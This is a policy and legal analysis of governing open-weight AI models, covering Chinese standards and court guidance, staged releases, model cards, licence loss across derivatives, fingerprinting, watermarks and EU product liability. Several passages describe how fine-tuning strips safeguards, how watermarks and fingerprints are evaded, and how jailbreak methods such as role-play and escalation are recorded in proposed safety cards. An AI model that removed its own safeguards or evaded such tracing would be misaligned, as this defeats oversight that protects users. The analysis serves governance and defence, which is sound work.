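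A more detailed national standard includes procedures for keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission, according to the introduction to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. CSET doubts that the stricter parts are enforceable, given the fierce competition and the pace of new models. A company that builds a chatbot from someone else's weights can't apply these procedures to the original training, because it has already finished.

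### What TC260 asks of open-model developers

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already found growing concern in version 2.0 about the abuse of open models.

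全国网络安全标准化技术委员会's *人工智能安全治理框架3.0* (2026) lists weaknesses in both closed and open models. The developer of a closed model designs the safeguards alone, so outsiders cannot easily audit them and users cannot adjust them. People can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy. The framework calls for separate responsibilities for developers, service providers and users.

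According to Tse and colleagues, TC260 wants open-model developers and open-source communities to work out shared rules, tell people who download a model about its risks and their own security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. On Heron's download page, this might mean a warning that fine-tuning can weaken the refusals, a note that deployers need their own monitoring, and a ban on using the model to write malware. A criminal would ignore all three, but the two-person firm would learn that it should test Heron Clinic again before publishing it.

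The framework grades risk by how capable a system is, where people use it and how widely. Heron's developer can measure the model's capability before release but can only guess where and how widely people will use it.

Testing is another weak point. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster 央视新闻, Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's technical centre says China urgently needs routine professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that lets an attacker take control or trigger bad behaviour. Until those tests exist, a chatbot builder has few independent ways to check the developer's disclosures.

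### A conditional exemption from liability

China still has no dedicated AI law, as the Supreme People's Court notes in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). The government's five-year plan calls for work on rules about the responsibilities of developers, operators and users. Legal scholars have proposed a Model AI Law, an unofficial draft that would reduce or remove liability for developers of free, open-source AI who have suitable safety measures in place. On 7 September 2026, the court published 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, one of which covers open-source software.

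虎嗅网's *最高院出台新规* (2026) quotes that article in full. Under it, courts should consider the type of licence, its restrictions, the developer's safety measures and how much the developer has disclosed, then grant an appropriate exemption from liability. The exemption also covers later developers and providers, so the two-person firm could ask for an exemption for Heron Clinic.

The article then describes a more definite case, in which someone provides "some of the code modules" needed for AI development, free and open source, and publicly explains their functions and safety risks. If another person uses those modules in a way that infringes somebody's rights, the court may find the original provider not liable.

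It is unclear whether this covers Heron. A file of weights is not code in the ordinary sense, and a complete trained model is more than a module. The article also appears among the rules on intellectual property, so it may help a developer less when its model has injured a patient than when it has copied a novel. Even if every condition is met, the judge decides whether to apply the article, because it says "may".

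The reasoning behind the exemption does suit open weights. *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (安, 2026) reports a commentary in which court officials say that, because free open-source developers do not profit from licensing and usually cannot control what others do with their work, they should have a lighter duty of care than commercial developers. Moonshot earns nothing from licensing its weights, but it also sells access to the same model, so a judge might still ask whether the free release helps to sell the service.

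The lawyer You Yunting, who wrote the 虎嗅网 article, doubts that the main Chinese developers would currently qualify. He read the licences of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and found disclaimers of liability but no description of what the models do or their risks. He thinks a disclaimer does not count as disclosing risk. He recommends adding the model's intended uses, known limitations, safety risks and prohibited uses, along with advice for deployers and a way to report flaws.

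You is right about the disclaimers, but the court's text only requires a public explanation and does not say it must be in the licence. A detailed model card, the document that usually accompanies a release, might be enough and could also be safer. You suggests restricting high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, but if the licence broadly bans such uses, the developer might lose its open-source exemption in the EU. A warning in the model card would inform the clinics without limiting what the licence allows.

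The guidance sets stricter duties for companies that run a service. According to 人民法院报's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), if a chatbot's output damages someone's reputation or privacy and that person notifies the provider, the provider must promptly take steps such as stopping the output. A provider that fails to do so is liable for the damage. The chatbot's builder can stop the output within hours by adding a filter.

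人民法院报's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) describes the court's guidance as a normative document, which is less formal than a judicial interpretation. Judges can rely on the guidance in their reasoning, but it doesn't have the force of legislation.

| Document | Status | Developer that only publishes weights | Company that builds a public chatbot on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Binding | Probably no duties | Responsible for content and complaints; some services need an assessment and registration |
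| National standard for generative AI services | Recommended | Not directly addressed | Detailed practices for data and safety |
| TC260 framework 3.0, 2026 | Advice | Disclose risks, specify prohibited uses, explain users' security responsibilities | Follow the guidance for deploying and running AI applications |
| Supreme People's Court guidance, 2026 | Guidance for judges | Possible exemption if the release is free and the risks are public | Liable for some harmful output if it ignores a complaint |

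### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

None of these documents requires a developer to delay a dangerous open model, so Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 by its own choice. The company had trained the model to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. On a test of finding known flaws, it scored 84.5%, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, it came third among the models Z.ai tested, behind the same two.

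On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced the model and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. At first, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. The same day, Z.ai opened a public register of flaws its models had found. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported 2,436 of these flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for their maintainers.

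Z.ai then widened access and offered the model through an API. It published the weights last, once it considered the safety evaluations complete. By 8 September, You had found the model's licence on Hugging Face.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia AI wrote its risk framework with Z.ai, so he is not a detached observer, but nobody seems to have produced an earlier example. The delay gave maintainers a chance to fix flaws before anyone could run the model privately. Two weeks is a short time, because a project has to write each fix and its users then have to install it. The later demonstration that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks relied on the gap between those two steps.

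The restrictions were also temporary. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts them with OpenAI's and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. Fine-tuning could probably undo any safeguards the company had added during the delay.

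Publishing such a model can help defenders. Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after American models had refused to help. But attackers also use open tools. In the week of the GLM-5.3 announcement, the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

Z.ai showed that a company can release an open model in stages in a competitive market without losing much time. But it chose the partners, set the length of the delay and judged the results itself. A competitor could skip all of these steps without breaking any of the Chinese rules described here.

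### DeepSeek's own limits

DeepSeek has since written down when it would withhold weights. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports on a policy summary that the company published on 3 December. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it sorts models into three levels:

| Level | How DeepSeek assesses the model | Open release |
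|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest model in a reference group of open models | Allowed |
| L2 | Level with or above that model, but below a reference group at the frontier | Allowed if it meets extra conditions |
| L3 | The top level | Only with a documented safety margin below DeepSeek's red lines |

DeepSeek says it will not release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. The first two levels compare a model with other developers' releases, so they will loosen over time, as other marginal-risk tests do. The red lines at L3 could prevent this if they stay fixed.

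An ethics committee of at least seven people oversees the policy. Its members come from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, so people who want to release a model help decide whether it is safe. DeepSeek also commissioned an outside assessment of its V4-Pro model from Concordia AI, which published the results on 25 November. But the policy is voluntary, and DeepSeek can rewrite it.

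### When the model is used abroad

The Interim Measures protect the public in mainland China. If Heron's developer is in Hangzhou and the clinics are in France, the Measures do not cover the service the patients use. French and EU authorities would apply their own rules. The Chinese court's exemption would probably not help the developer, because a French court would normally apply French law to an injury suffered in France.

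Those rules are harder to apply to the developer, because the EU's open-source exemption means it doesn't have to appoint a representative, and it may have no other presence in Europe. If the developer also sells API access there, the Commission can restrict that service, and the developer could lose revenue. A developer that only publishes weights can ignore a letter from the Commission with few consequences.

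According to Tse and colleagues, hosting platforms and deployers are the main parties that can still control access to an open model or monitor its use. They consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to cause harm.

A European regulator can deal with Hugging Face, which does business in Europe. But Chinese developers also publish on ModelScope, a hosting site founded by Alibaba, so removing the files from Hugging Face may only send people there. The regulator can reach the clinics much more easily and order them to stop using Heron Clinic. The clinics could also be held responsible for a training fault they had no way to find. They could reduce that risk by getting the model from a European supplier that tests it and accepts responsibility by contract, but paying the supplier would use up some of the savings that made a free model attractive.

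China has the same problem with foreign open models. The Interim Measures let the Cyberspace Administration call for technical measures, such as blocking, against foreign AI services that break Chinese rules. Such measures work against a chatbot on a foreign server, but not against a copy of gpt-oss that someone in Shanghai has already downloaded.

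## Do documentation and licence terms survive as a model is passed on?

When the two-person firm fine-tunes Heron to make Heron Clinic, the new model automatically keeps most of what Heron learned, but the firm has to copy or rewrite the documentation and licence terms itself. The pharmacy that later modifies Heron Clinic has to do the same, and modifiers often do neither. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined more than two million models on Hugging Face and found that public evidence of use restrictions halves roughly every 1.3 modifications.

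### What a model card should contain

Most releases come with a model card, a document format that researchers at Google proposed in 2019 and Hugging Face later adopted. Hugging Face's cards combine a free-text description with a machine-readable header that has fields for details such as the licence and the base model.

The two-person firm would want Heron's card to explain where the training data came from, which safeguards the developer trained into the model and how easily fine-tuning removes them. The clinics would want to know which uses have been tested, how the model tends to fail and what is still untested.

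Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, argue that most cards fall well short of this. They examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026:

| What the developer provided | Models out of 500 |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 |
| An explicit licence | 425 |
| Safety-specific information | 376 |
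| An acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses | 106 |

The more popular models were no better documented than the rest. Documentation depended more on the developer's habits, and model cards from Meta and Google generally contained more safety terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen models.

Chae and colleagues measured safety coverage by searching the cards for keywords, which overstates how much they cover. The keyword list for chemical, biological and nuclear risks includes every word that starts with "capabilit", so a card that mentions "multilingual capabilities" would count. They found at least one word from that list in 256 cards, but far fewer may have discussed weapons.

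The cards' omissions were a bigger problem. Developers often warned in the safety section that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining what they had tested or what made the safeguards fail. They also rarely disclosed in any standard way that they had trained a model on another model's answers, so a modifier could not tell which earlier model the refusals and biases came from.

The paper proposes a "safety card" in which the developer first names the base model and any other model that supplied training data, feedback or answers to imitate. The developer then describes each stage of safety training and whether people or another AI system gave the feedback. The card also includes how the model responds to a direct harmful request, the same request reworded, a role-play and a conversation that gradually escalates, along with how much effort it took to bypass the safeguards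 and which method worked best. Ordinary benchmark scores are optional.

Chae and colleagues designed the card to fit the EU's Model Documentation Form, which is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice:

| Subject in the EU form | Matching part of the safety card |
|---|---|
| Training data and where it came from | Upstream models, synthetic data and filtering |
| Capabilities and limitations | Results of misuse tests, known failures and untested areas |
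| Copyright and data sources | Whether the developer documented its sources and checked copyright compliance |
| Intended uses and restrictions | Intended and discouraged uses, with links to the licence and use policy |

The safety card has no field for energy use, which the EU documentation must cover, and gives training compute only as a range. Heron would fall into the lowest range, below 10²⁵ FLOP, which would not help the medical publisher work out a third of Heron's compute. Even so, a completed card would give the recruiter much of the information that the EU's open-source exemption lets Heron's developer leave out.

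The card is voluntary and self-reported by the developer. Chae and colleagues suggest outside audits and checks by hosts. They acknowledge that long compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform anyone, but they expect people who work with models to be more expert than ordinary consumers. The two-person firm is more likely to have that expertise than the clinics are.

Documentation can also be passed on with a model it no longer describes accurately. If the firm copies Heron's card onto Heron Clinic's page, the clinics may read that the model refuses 95% of harmful requests, although fine-tuning has weakened the refusals. The proposed card therefore covers only one release, and anyone who publishes a derivative is supposed to test it again and update or replace the card.

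### Thinner cards and looser licences

Derivatives usually come with less documentation than their parents. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, about two-thirds of which had a model card. Where both parent and derivative had one, the parent's was about twice as long on average. About 30% of derivatives had a card containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", probably because fine-tuning software had written it. Such a card is unlikely to report a new safety test.

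The licence also changed in 15% of 320,065 links between a parent model and a derivative, mostly from restrictive to permissive. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. Gemma derivatives with a different licence most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains those terms.

More licence terms disappear when people build models into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) covered 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where developers built a model into an application, they replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

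Permissive licences also have conditions, chiefly that people keep the licence text and copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found that only 4.2% of the models they checked with an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD label included the full licence text. Only 5.75% of the applications built on models with complete notices kept those notices. They argue that without the text, users cannot be sure what the developer has permitted. A developer that labelled its own model "MIT" would probably struggle to sue someone who relied on the label, but a cautious company might still want to ask the developer to confirm the terms.

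### How far use restrictions travel

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models with licences that restrict use through acceptable use policies have been gaining download share from models with licences that allow any use.

Xu and colleagues traced what happens to such restrictions in a snapshot of 2,142,823 repositories from October 2025. To reconstruct the lineages, they first read the fields that name a base model, then searched the text of the cards and looked for clues in the models' names, such as suffixes that mark compressed versions. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026), which covers 2.56 million models, also combines several kinds of metadata because no single field is complete.

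This gave Xu and colleagues 1,033,781 links between models. They checked their method on 417 repositories, using GPT-5 as the judge. By that standard, about 94% of the links they found were correct, and they found about 94% of the links that existed. The method did worse on models with no parent, wrongly assigning a parent to nearly a third of them.

A program then looked for use restrictions in each licence, such as "must not" close to a mention of malware or surveillance. The researchers started from original models with such restrictions and followed their descendants for up to ten steps. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction roughly followed this curve:

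*share remaining ≈ 0.5^(steps / 1.31)*

By this formula, 59% still show a restriction after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

A restriction can remain legally binding after the evidence of it has gone, but an auditor working from public information could not tell whether it applied. Xu and colleagues separately measured how often such an auditor could determine a model's terms, counting each of 133,812 descendants once. After one step, the evidence was sufficient for only 38% of models. The figure was sometimes above half over the next three steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because it is the first at which an auditor could determine the terms for fewer than 20% of models.

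Much of the loss happens at the first step, so seven steps should not be treated as a safe distance. If Xu and colleagues had set the threshold at 40% of models instead of 20%, the horizon would have been a single step. Models further down the chain also get little use. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, only 7% of downloads go to models two or more derivations from the original.

Missing licence information was the main cause, and merging added a little. Among merged models whose parents had conflicting terms, 6.6% had a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% of those whose parents all had restrictive licences.

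Openness alone does not seem to explain the loss. Xu and colleagues ran a similar analysis on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, starting from packages with strict licences. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average licence strictness of the packages that depended on them fell to 0.53 after one step, then levelled off at between 0.30 and 0.42 from the third step to the fifth. Software packages normally list the other packages they need because they will not work without them, whereas Heron Clinic works without any mention of Heron. The comparison is loose because the PyPI figures measure how strict a licence is, while the Hugging Face figures measure whether any use restriction is visible.

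### Why a copied restriction may still fail

Suppose Heron's licence bans fraud and every derivative repeats the ban. Heron's developer might still be unable to enforce it.

Open licences are mainly copyright licences. They permit, on certain conditions, copying that the law would otherwise forbid. But copyright generally requires a human author, and a training process produced Heron's weights. No precedent settles whether weights qualify, but Chae and colleagues think they are less likely to than source code. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, people may not need permission to copy them, and the conditions attached to that permission lose much of their force.

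The developer could argue instead that users had agreed to a contract. This argument is strongest if users had to accept the terms before downloading. American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, and someone who got Heron from a friend may never have seen the terms.

Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the model cards do not mention it. Most of the models come with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and a user who relied on that licence would have a good argument that the policy did not apply.

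Even a valid restriction needs someone to enforce it. Heron's developer would first have to find the fraudster, which would be hard because he is unlikely to publish a model card. Even if the developer found him, he might be abroad or have no money, and the developer would have to pay for a lawsuit over a product it gives away. The victim has a stronger reason to sue but is not a party to the licence. The usual penalty for a breach is losing the licence, but the fraudster would still have his copy of the model.

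Chae and colleagues have redrafted Apache 2.0 to address some of these problems. Their version covers other rights besides copyright, includes a use policy and lets the developer end the licence of anyone who seriously breaches it. If someone uses the model to train another one and distributes the result, the new model's name must begin with the original's, which would make it easier to trace which model it came from. The redraft removes the kind of contradiction found in Qwen's terms, but it cannot create a copyright in weights or reveal who is using them. Restrictions are still worth including because legitimate companies usually try to follow their licences.

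### Tracing ancestry from the weights

If the documentation is missing or false, an auditor can examine the model itself. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) gives the example of a company that pays an outside firm to fine-tune a model and wants to check that the result came from the base model it specified. A model's ancestry also matters for safety, because attacks designed for a parent model tend to work better on its derivatives than attacks designed for an unrelated model.

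Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a derivative keeps numerical patterns from its parent that a fingerprinting tool can compare. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of downloading all 15 gigabytes. In a test of 15 models against eight possible parents, it correctly identified the parent of all 13 models that had one on the list and reported no false matches among the other 107 pairings. It can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model.

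That is a good result, but the test was small. With no errors in 107 independent trials, the true rate of false alarms could still be almost 3%. Hugging Face had about 2.9 million models in July 2026, so checking them all with a false alarm rate of even 0.1% would wrongly link about 2,900 to Heron. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) lists chance matches in large collections, merging and deliberate attempts to disguise a model among the problems that need more study. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, warn that some existing methods can support false claims of ownership.

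Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make. They cite a dispute from July 2025, when an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied copying Qwen. The group's analysis then went offline, and no neutral party was able to repeat it.

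Fingerprints cannot detect distillation, because a model trained on Heron's answers does not contain Heron's weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a test that separates true descendants from distilled models, which is useful in a dispute over copied weights. But a distilled model may still inherit Heron's faults.

Most of these tests show that two models are related but not which came first. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, solve this by adding a third model from the same family. Suppose someone else has fine-tuned Heron to write Welsh. Starting from Heron, the changes that lead to Heron Clinic and to the Welsh version usually have little in common. Starting from Heron Clinic, the changes that lead back to Heron and across to the Welsh version overlap, because both involve undoing the medical training. The model with less overlap is probably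 the parent:

*overlap measured from the parent = ρ*

*overlap measured from the child = (λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)*

Here ρ is the similarity between the medical and Welsh changes, and λ is the size of the medical changes relative to the Welsh ones. If the two sets of changes are unrelated and equally large, the overlap is 0 from Heron and about 0.71 from Heron Clinic. The test works as long as ρ is less than half of λ. If the medical changes were a tenth as large as the Welsh ones, the test would fail at a similarity of 0.05 or more.

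The test put 95.3% of parent–child pairs in the right order across 176 language models from 16 families. Li and colleagues took the correct answers from Hugging Face's metadata and descriptions, so those answers depended on what people had declared when uploading.

An outsider cannot run these tests on a model that a company offers only as a service. Other researchers have developed a test that uses only a model's answers. In a trial by Li and colleagues, it identified 146 of 160 true derivatives and wrongly matched one of 2,400 other pairs.

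Even when a match is certain, it can show only that Heron Clinic came from Heron, not who modified it, whether it still refuses dangerous requests or whether anyone broke the licence.

### Watermarks and signatures

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output that lets someone with the right key recognise the model's text. The developer of a closed model can add the pattern as its servers choose each word. Users of an open model control that step and can skip it, so the developer has to train the pattern into the weights.

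*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested several such watermarks on a Llama 2 model. Nearly all survived compression, but none survived full fine-tuning on general web text. With one leading method, the detector recognised 99% of watermarked passages before fine-tuning and 35% after 500 steps. Merging the model half and half with the original, unmarked version reduced the detection rate to 50%.

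In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) have since made watermarks more likely to survive merging. While training the watermark, they repeatedly simulate a merge with an unmarked model and adjust the weights so that the pattern would survive it. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average. Fine-tuning still typically cut detection from about 98% to between 15% and 40%. The researchers designed the watermark for ordinary merges, but Tse and colleagues point out that someone can deliberately remove such a label by fine-tuning or editing the weights.

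A watermark in a fraudulent email might show that the text came from Heron or a close derivative. It would not identify the sender, and the absence of a watermark would not rule Heron out.

Xu and colleagues suggest cryptographic signatures, among other measures. Heron's developer could sign the weights together with the card and licence, and the clinics could then check that nobody had altered any of them. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the two-person firm would have to sign Heron Clinic separately. It would also have to include a link to the signed original, and a dishonest modifier would leave that link out.

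### What hosts can do

Hosts could ask for the missing information, but for now Hugging Face leaves most of this to uploaders:

| Measure | Current practice on Hugging Face | How a model can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Name the parent model | An optional field that nobody verifies | The uploader leaves it blank or names the wrong model |
| Restrict downloads | Developers can make people request access or accept terms | Someone with access posts an unrestricted copy |
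| Check ancestry from the weights | Outsiders can do this with their own tools | The modifier disguises or distils the model |
| Remove the model | At the host's discretion | People keep their copies or upload them elsewhere |

Bin Adil and Aamir cite research showing that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Some are original models, but many are not. Hugging Face has asked volunteers to fill in the missing information by hand.

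Chae and colleagues want hosts to go further by making people acknowledge a model's safety information before downloading it, collecting reports of misuse, and delisting or removing models repeatedly linked to misuse. Hosts could also rank well-documented models higher in search results. These measures would make the terms harder to miss, and a record that someone accepted them would strengthen a contract claim.

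In one simulation, Xu and colleagues had a host deal with missing licence information by copying the terms from a model's ancestors. This left the seven-step horizon unchanged when the host covered a quarter of the affected models, and it worked reliably only when the host covered nearly all of them. Many lineages had no ancestor with clear terms to copy.

In another version of the simulation, the host required a declared licence for every affected model it covered and applied a restrictive one by default if there was none to inherit. The horizon then averaged 8.5 steps when the host covered half the models and about 20 when it covered three-quarters. The improvement is partly a matter of definition, because the simulation treats a model's terms as known once it has a label, even if that is only the host's default. A restrictive default could also discourage people from using a model that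 its developer meant to be free for any purpose.

A host could check what uploaders declare against the model's weights. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool takes about two minutes to check a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 machines could check 2.9 million models in about 40 days. But the tool's reference collection covers only 37 base models, and the host would need people to handle complaints from wrongly flagged uploaders.

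None of these checks would cover a version that the pharmacy kept private, or one that somebody uploaded to another site under a new name and without a model card.

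## Who pays when a modified model causes harm?

Suppose a patient in France doubles a dose on Heron Clinic's advice and ends up in hospital. Under the EU's new product liability rules, her best claim is probably against the clinics, because they built the messaging service that gave the advice. She may also have claims against the two-person firm, whose fine-tuning weakened Heron's safeguards, and against Heron's developer, but in each case only if the model was released as part of a business. The site that hosted the files will seldom have to pay.

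The new rules, set out in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. Models already on the EU market by then, such as gpt-oss, stay under a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product. But a substantially modified version published after that date is a new product, so it can fall under the new rules even if the original model does not.

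In this example, everyone acts after that date. Heron's developer gives away the weights and sells API access to the same model. The firm sells support for Heron Clinic. The patient's losses total €400,000.

### A claim without proof of fault

The patient has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, given how people can reasonably be expected to use it. A notice saying "this assistant may make mistakes" would not by itself make an unsafe service safe.

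The directive treats software as a product, whether people download it or use it over the internet, and it lists AI systems as an example. It does not mention model weights. It excludes information from the definition of a product, including the content of e-books and "mere source code", so Heron's developer could argue that weights are only information because they are a file of numbers. That argument is stronger for weights offered for download than for weights running inside a service. A component can be intangible, so a court would probably treat Heron Clinic as a component of the clinics' service.

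The clinics might say that dosage advice is information too. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product just because it printed harmful health advice about horseradish. But a columnist wrote that advice, whereas the clinics' software generated its answer. The new directive's preamble also says that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

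The clinics count as a manufacturer because they developed the service for their own use. If they had bought it from a software company, that company would be the manufacturer. The patient could still sue the clinics, but only under French medical negligence or contract law.

### When free software is exempt

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading software to an open repository does not by itself put it on the market, and the rules usually do not cover non-profit organisations. Supplying software in exchange for a price or personal data is commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

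A university that published Heron purely for research would therefore be exempt. The company is in a weaker position, because the directive also covers products supplied free of charge in the course of business. A court could decide that giving away Heron promotes the paid API. The company might reply that the download and the API are separate offers, and that nobody who takes the weights has to buy anything. The directive doesn't settle this question. Heron's developer can therefore be exempt from the AI Act's documentation duties because its licence is open, yet still be liable for a defective product because its release was commercial.

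If the developer is exempt, the patient still has a claim, because a business that builds free software into its own product is liable for defects in that software even if it didn't help write it. The clinics can't avoid this liability by citing the "as is" clause in Heron's licence, since no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person.

Contracts can affect who bears the cost afterwards. A business that uses a small software maker's component may agree not to seek repayment from the maker if the component is defective. The two-person firm could ask the clinics for such a promise, but the patient could still claim compensation from the firm.

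### What the firm changed

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplies it commercially, becomes its manufacturer. Product safety rules define which changes are substantial. Where they set no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk.

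Heron Clinic meets the second condition because its weaker safeguards increase the risk. It is less clear whether it meets the first. Turning a general model into a medical one looks like a change of purpose, but Heron's developer may have listed medical fine-tuning among the changes it expected. A careful risk assessment could therefore make the modification less likely to count as substantial. It is also unclear whether a court would borrow the Commission's one-third compute threshold from the AI Act, which the firm's fine-tuning falls far below.

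The firm may be liable anyway, because a business that puts its own name on a product presents itself as the manufacturer, and the firm called its model Heron Clinic. If it is liable only as a modifier, it can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not change. This is harder to prove for a fine-tuned model than for a repaired car. A mechanic who replaced the brakes can show that the steering failed, but fine-tuning can slightly change weights throughout the model, and nobody can identify the ones that hold the rule about doses.

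Heron's developer has a more obvious defence, because the defect probably did not exist when it released the model. It could produce tests showing that the original Heron told people to ask a pharmacist. The patient could reply that safeguards which fail after ordinary fine-tuning were defective from the start. Qi and colleagues published their results in 2023, so the developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the problem.

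The wording of the directive may deprive open developers of this defence. A manufacturer cannot use it if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control, and "control" includes changes by others that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". An open licence authorises everyone to change the model, so the directive, read literally, would treat the firm's modification as within the developer's control even if the developer had never heard of the firm. A developer that forbade modification would keep the defence.

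A court could avoid that result. Under the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to someone adding a component merely by making it technically possible or by not prohibiting it. Letting anyone modify a model is arguably closer to that than to approving a particular change. But an open licence actively permits modification, and no court has applied the new directive yet. Until one does, a company that publishes weights commercially cannot safely assume that its responsibility ends when someone else retrains them.

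### Foreign developers and hosts

When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue its importer or its authorised representative. The AI Act exempts most foreign developers of open models from appointing a representative. If Heron came from Hangzhou, the patient might therefore have one fewer party to sue in Europe, though the clinics would still be liable for the whole service.

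A host could be liable as a distributor if it supplies the model commercially and no EU-based manufacturer, importer or representative can be identified. It would have a month from the patient's request to name one of these or its own supplier. A platform that only puts buyers and sellers in touch is liable on these terms only if it leads the average consumer to believe that it is the supplier or controls the supplier. Most hosting sites show the uploader's name and sell nothing to patients, so this would rarely apply to them. If it did, a host that allowed anonymous uploads would have good reason to check uploaders' identities.

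### Getting the evidence

The patient's only evidence is the reply on her screen. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence, and may require them to compile new documents from what they have. If a defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if she shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

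If the case is too technical to prove in the usual way, she needs to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of her injury, and the court presumes the rest. She does not have to explain how the model works. Defendants can rebut any of these presumptions with their own evidence.

The directive's disclosure rule applies only to parties in the case. If the patient sues only the clinics, she cannot use the rule to get Heron's training records, which may be in another country. The rule would cover those records if she also sued the developer, but she would first need a plausible claim against the developer.

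### What the withdrawn directive would have covered

The product rules cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. Only people can claim, not companies. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not support a claim on their own. A job applicant unfairly rejected by the recruiter's tool would therefore have no claim under these rules, nor would a company whose network a criminal attacked using a modified Heron.

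The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. According to the Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, it would have covered damage from AI systems in every risk tier. It would also have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output.

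The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. People can still bring fault-based claims, but these fall under 27 national legal systems, and claimants won't get the help with evidence that the proposal would have given them. This affects a patient whose clinic bought its service from someone else. It also affects anyone harmed by a hobbyist's model that falls outside the product rules, because fault may be the only basis for suing the hobbyist.

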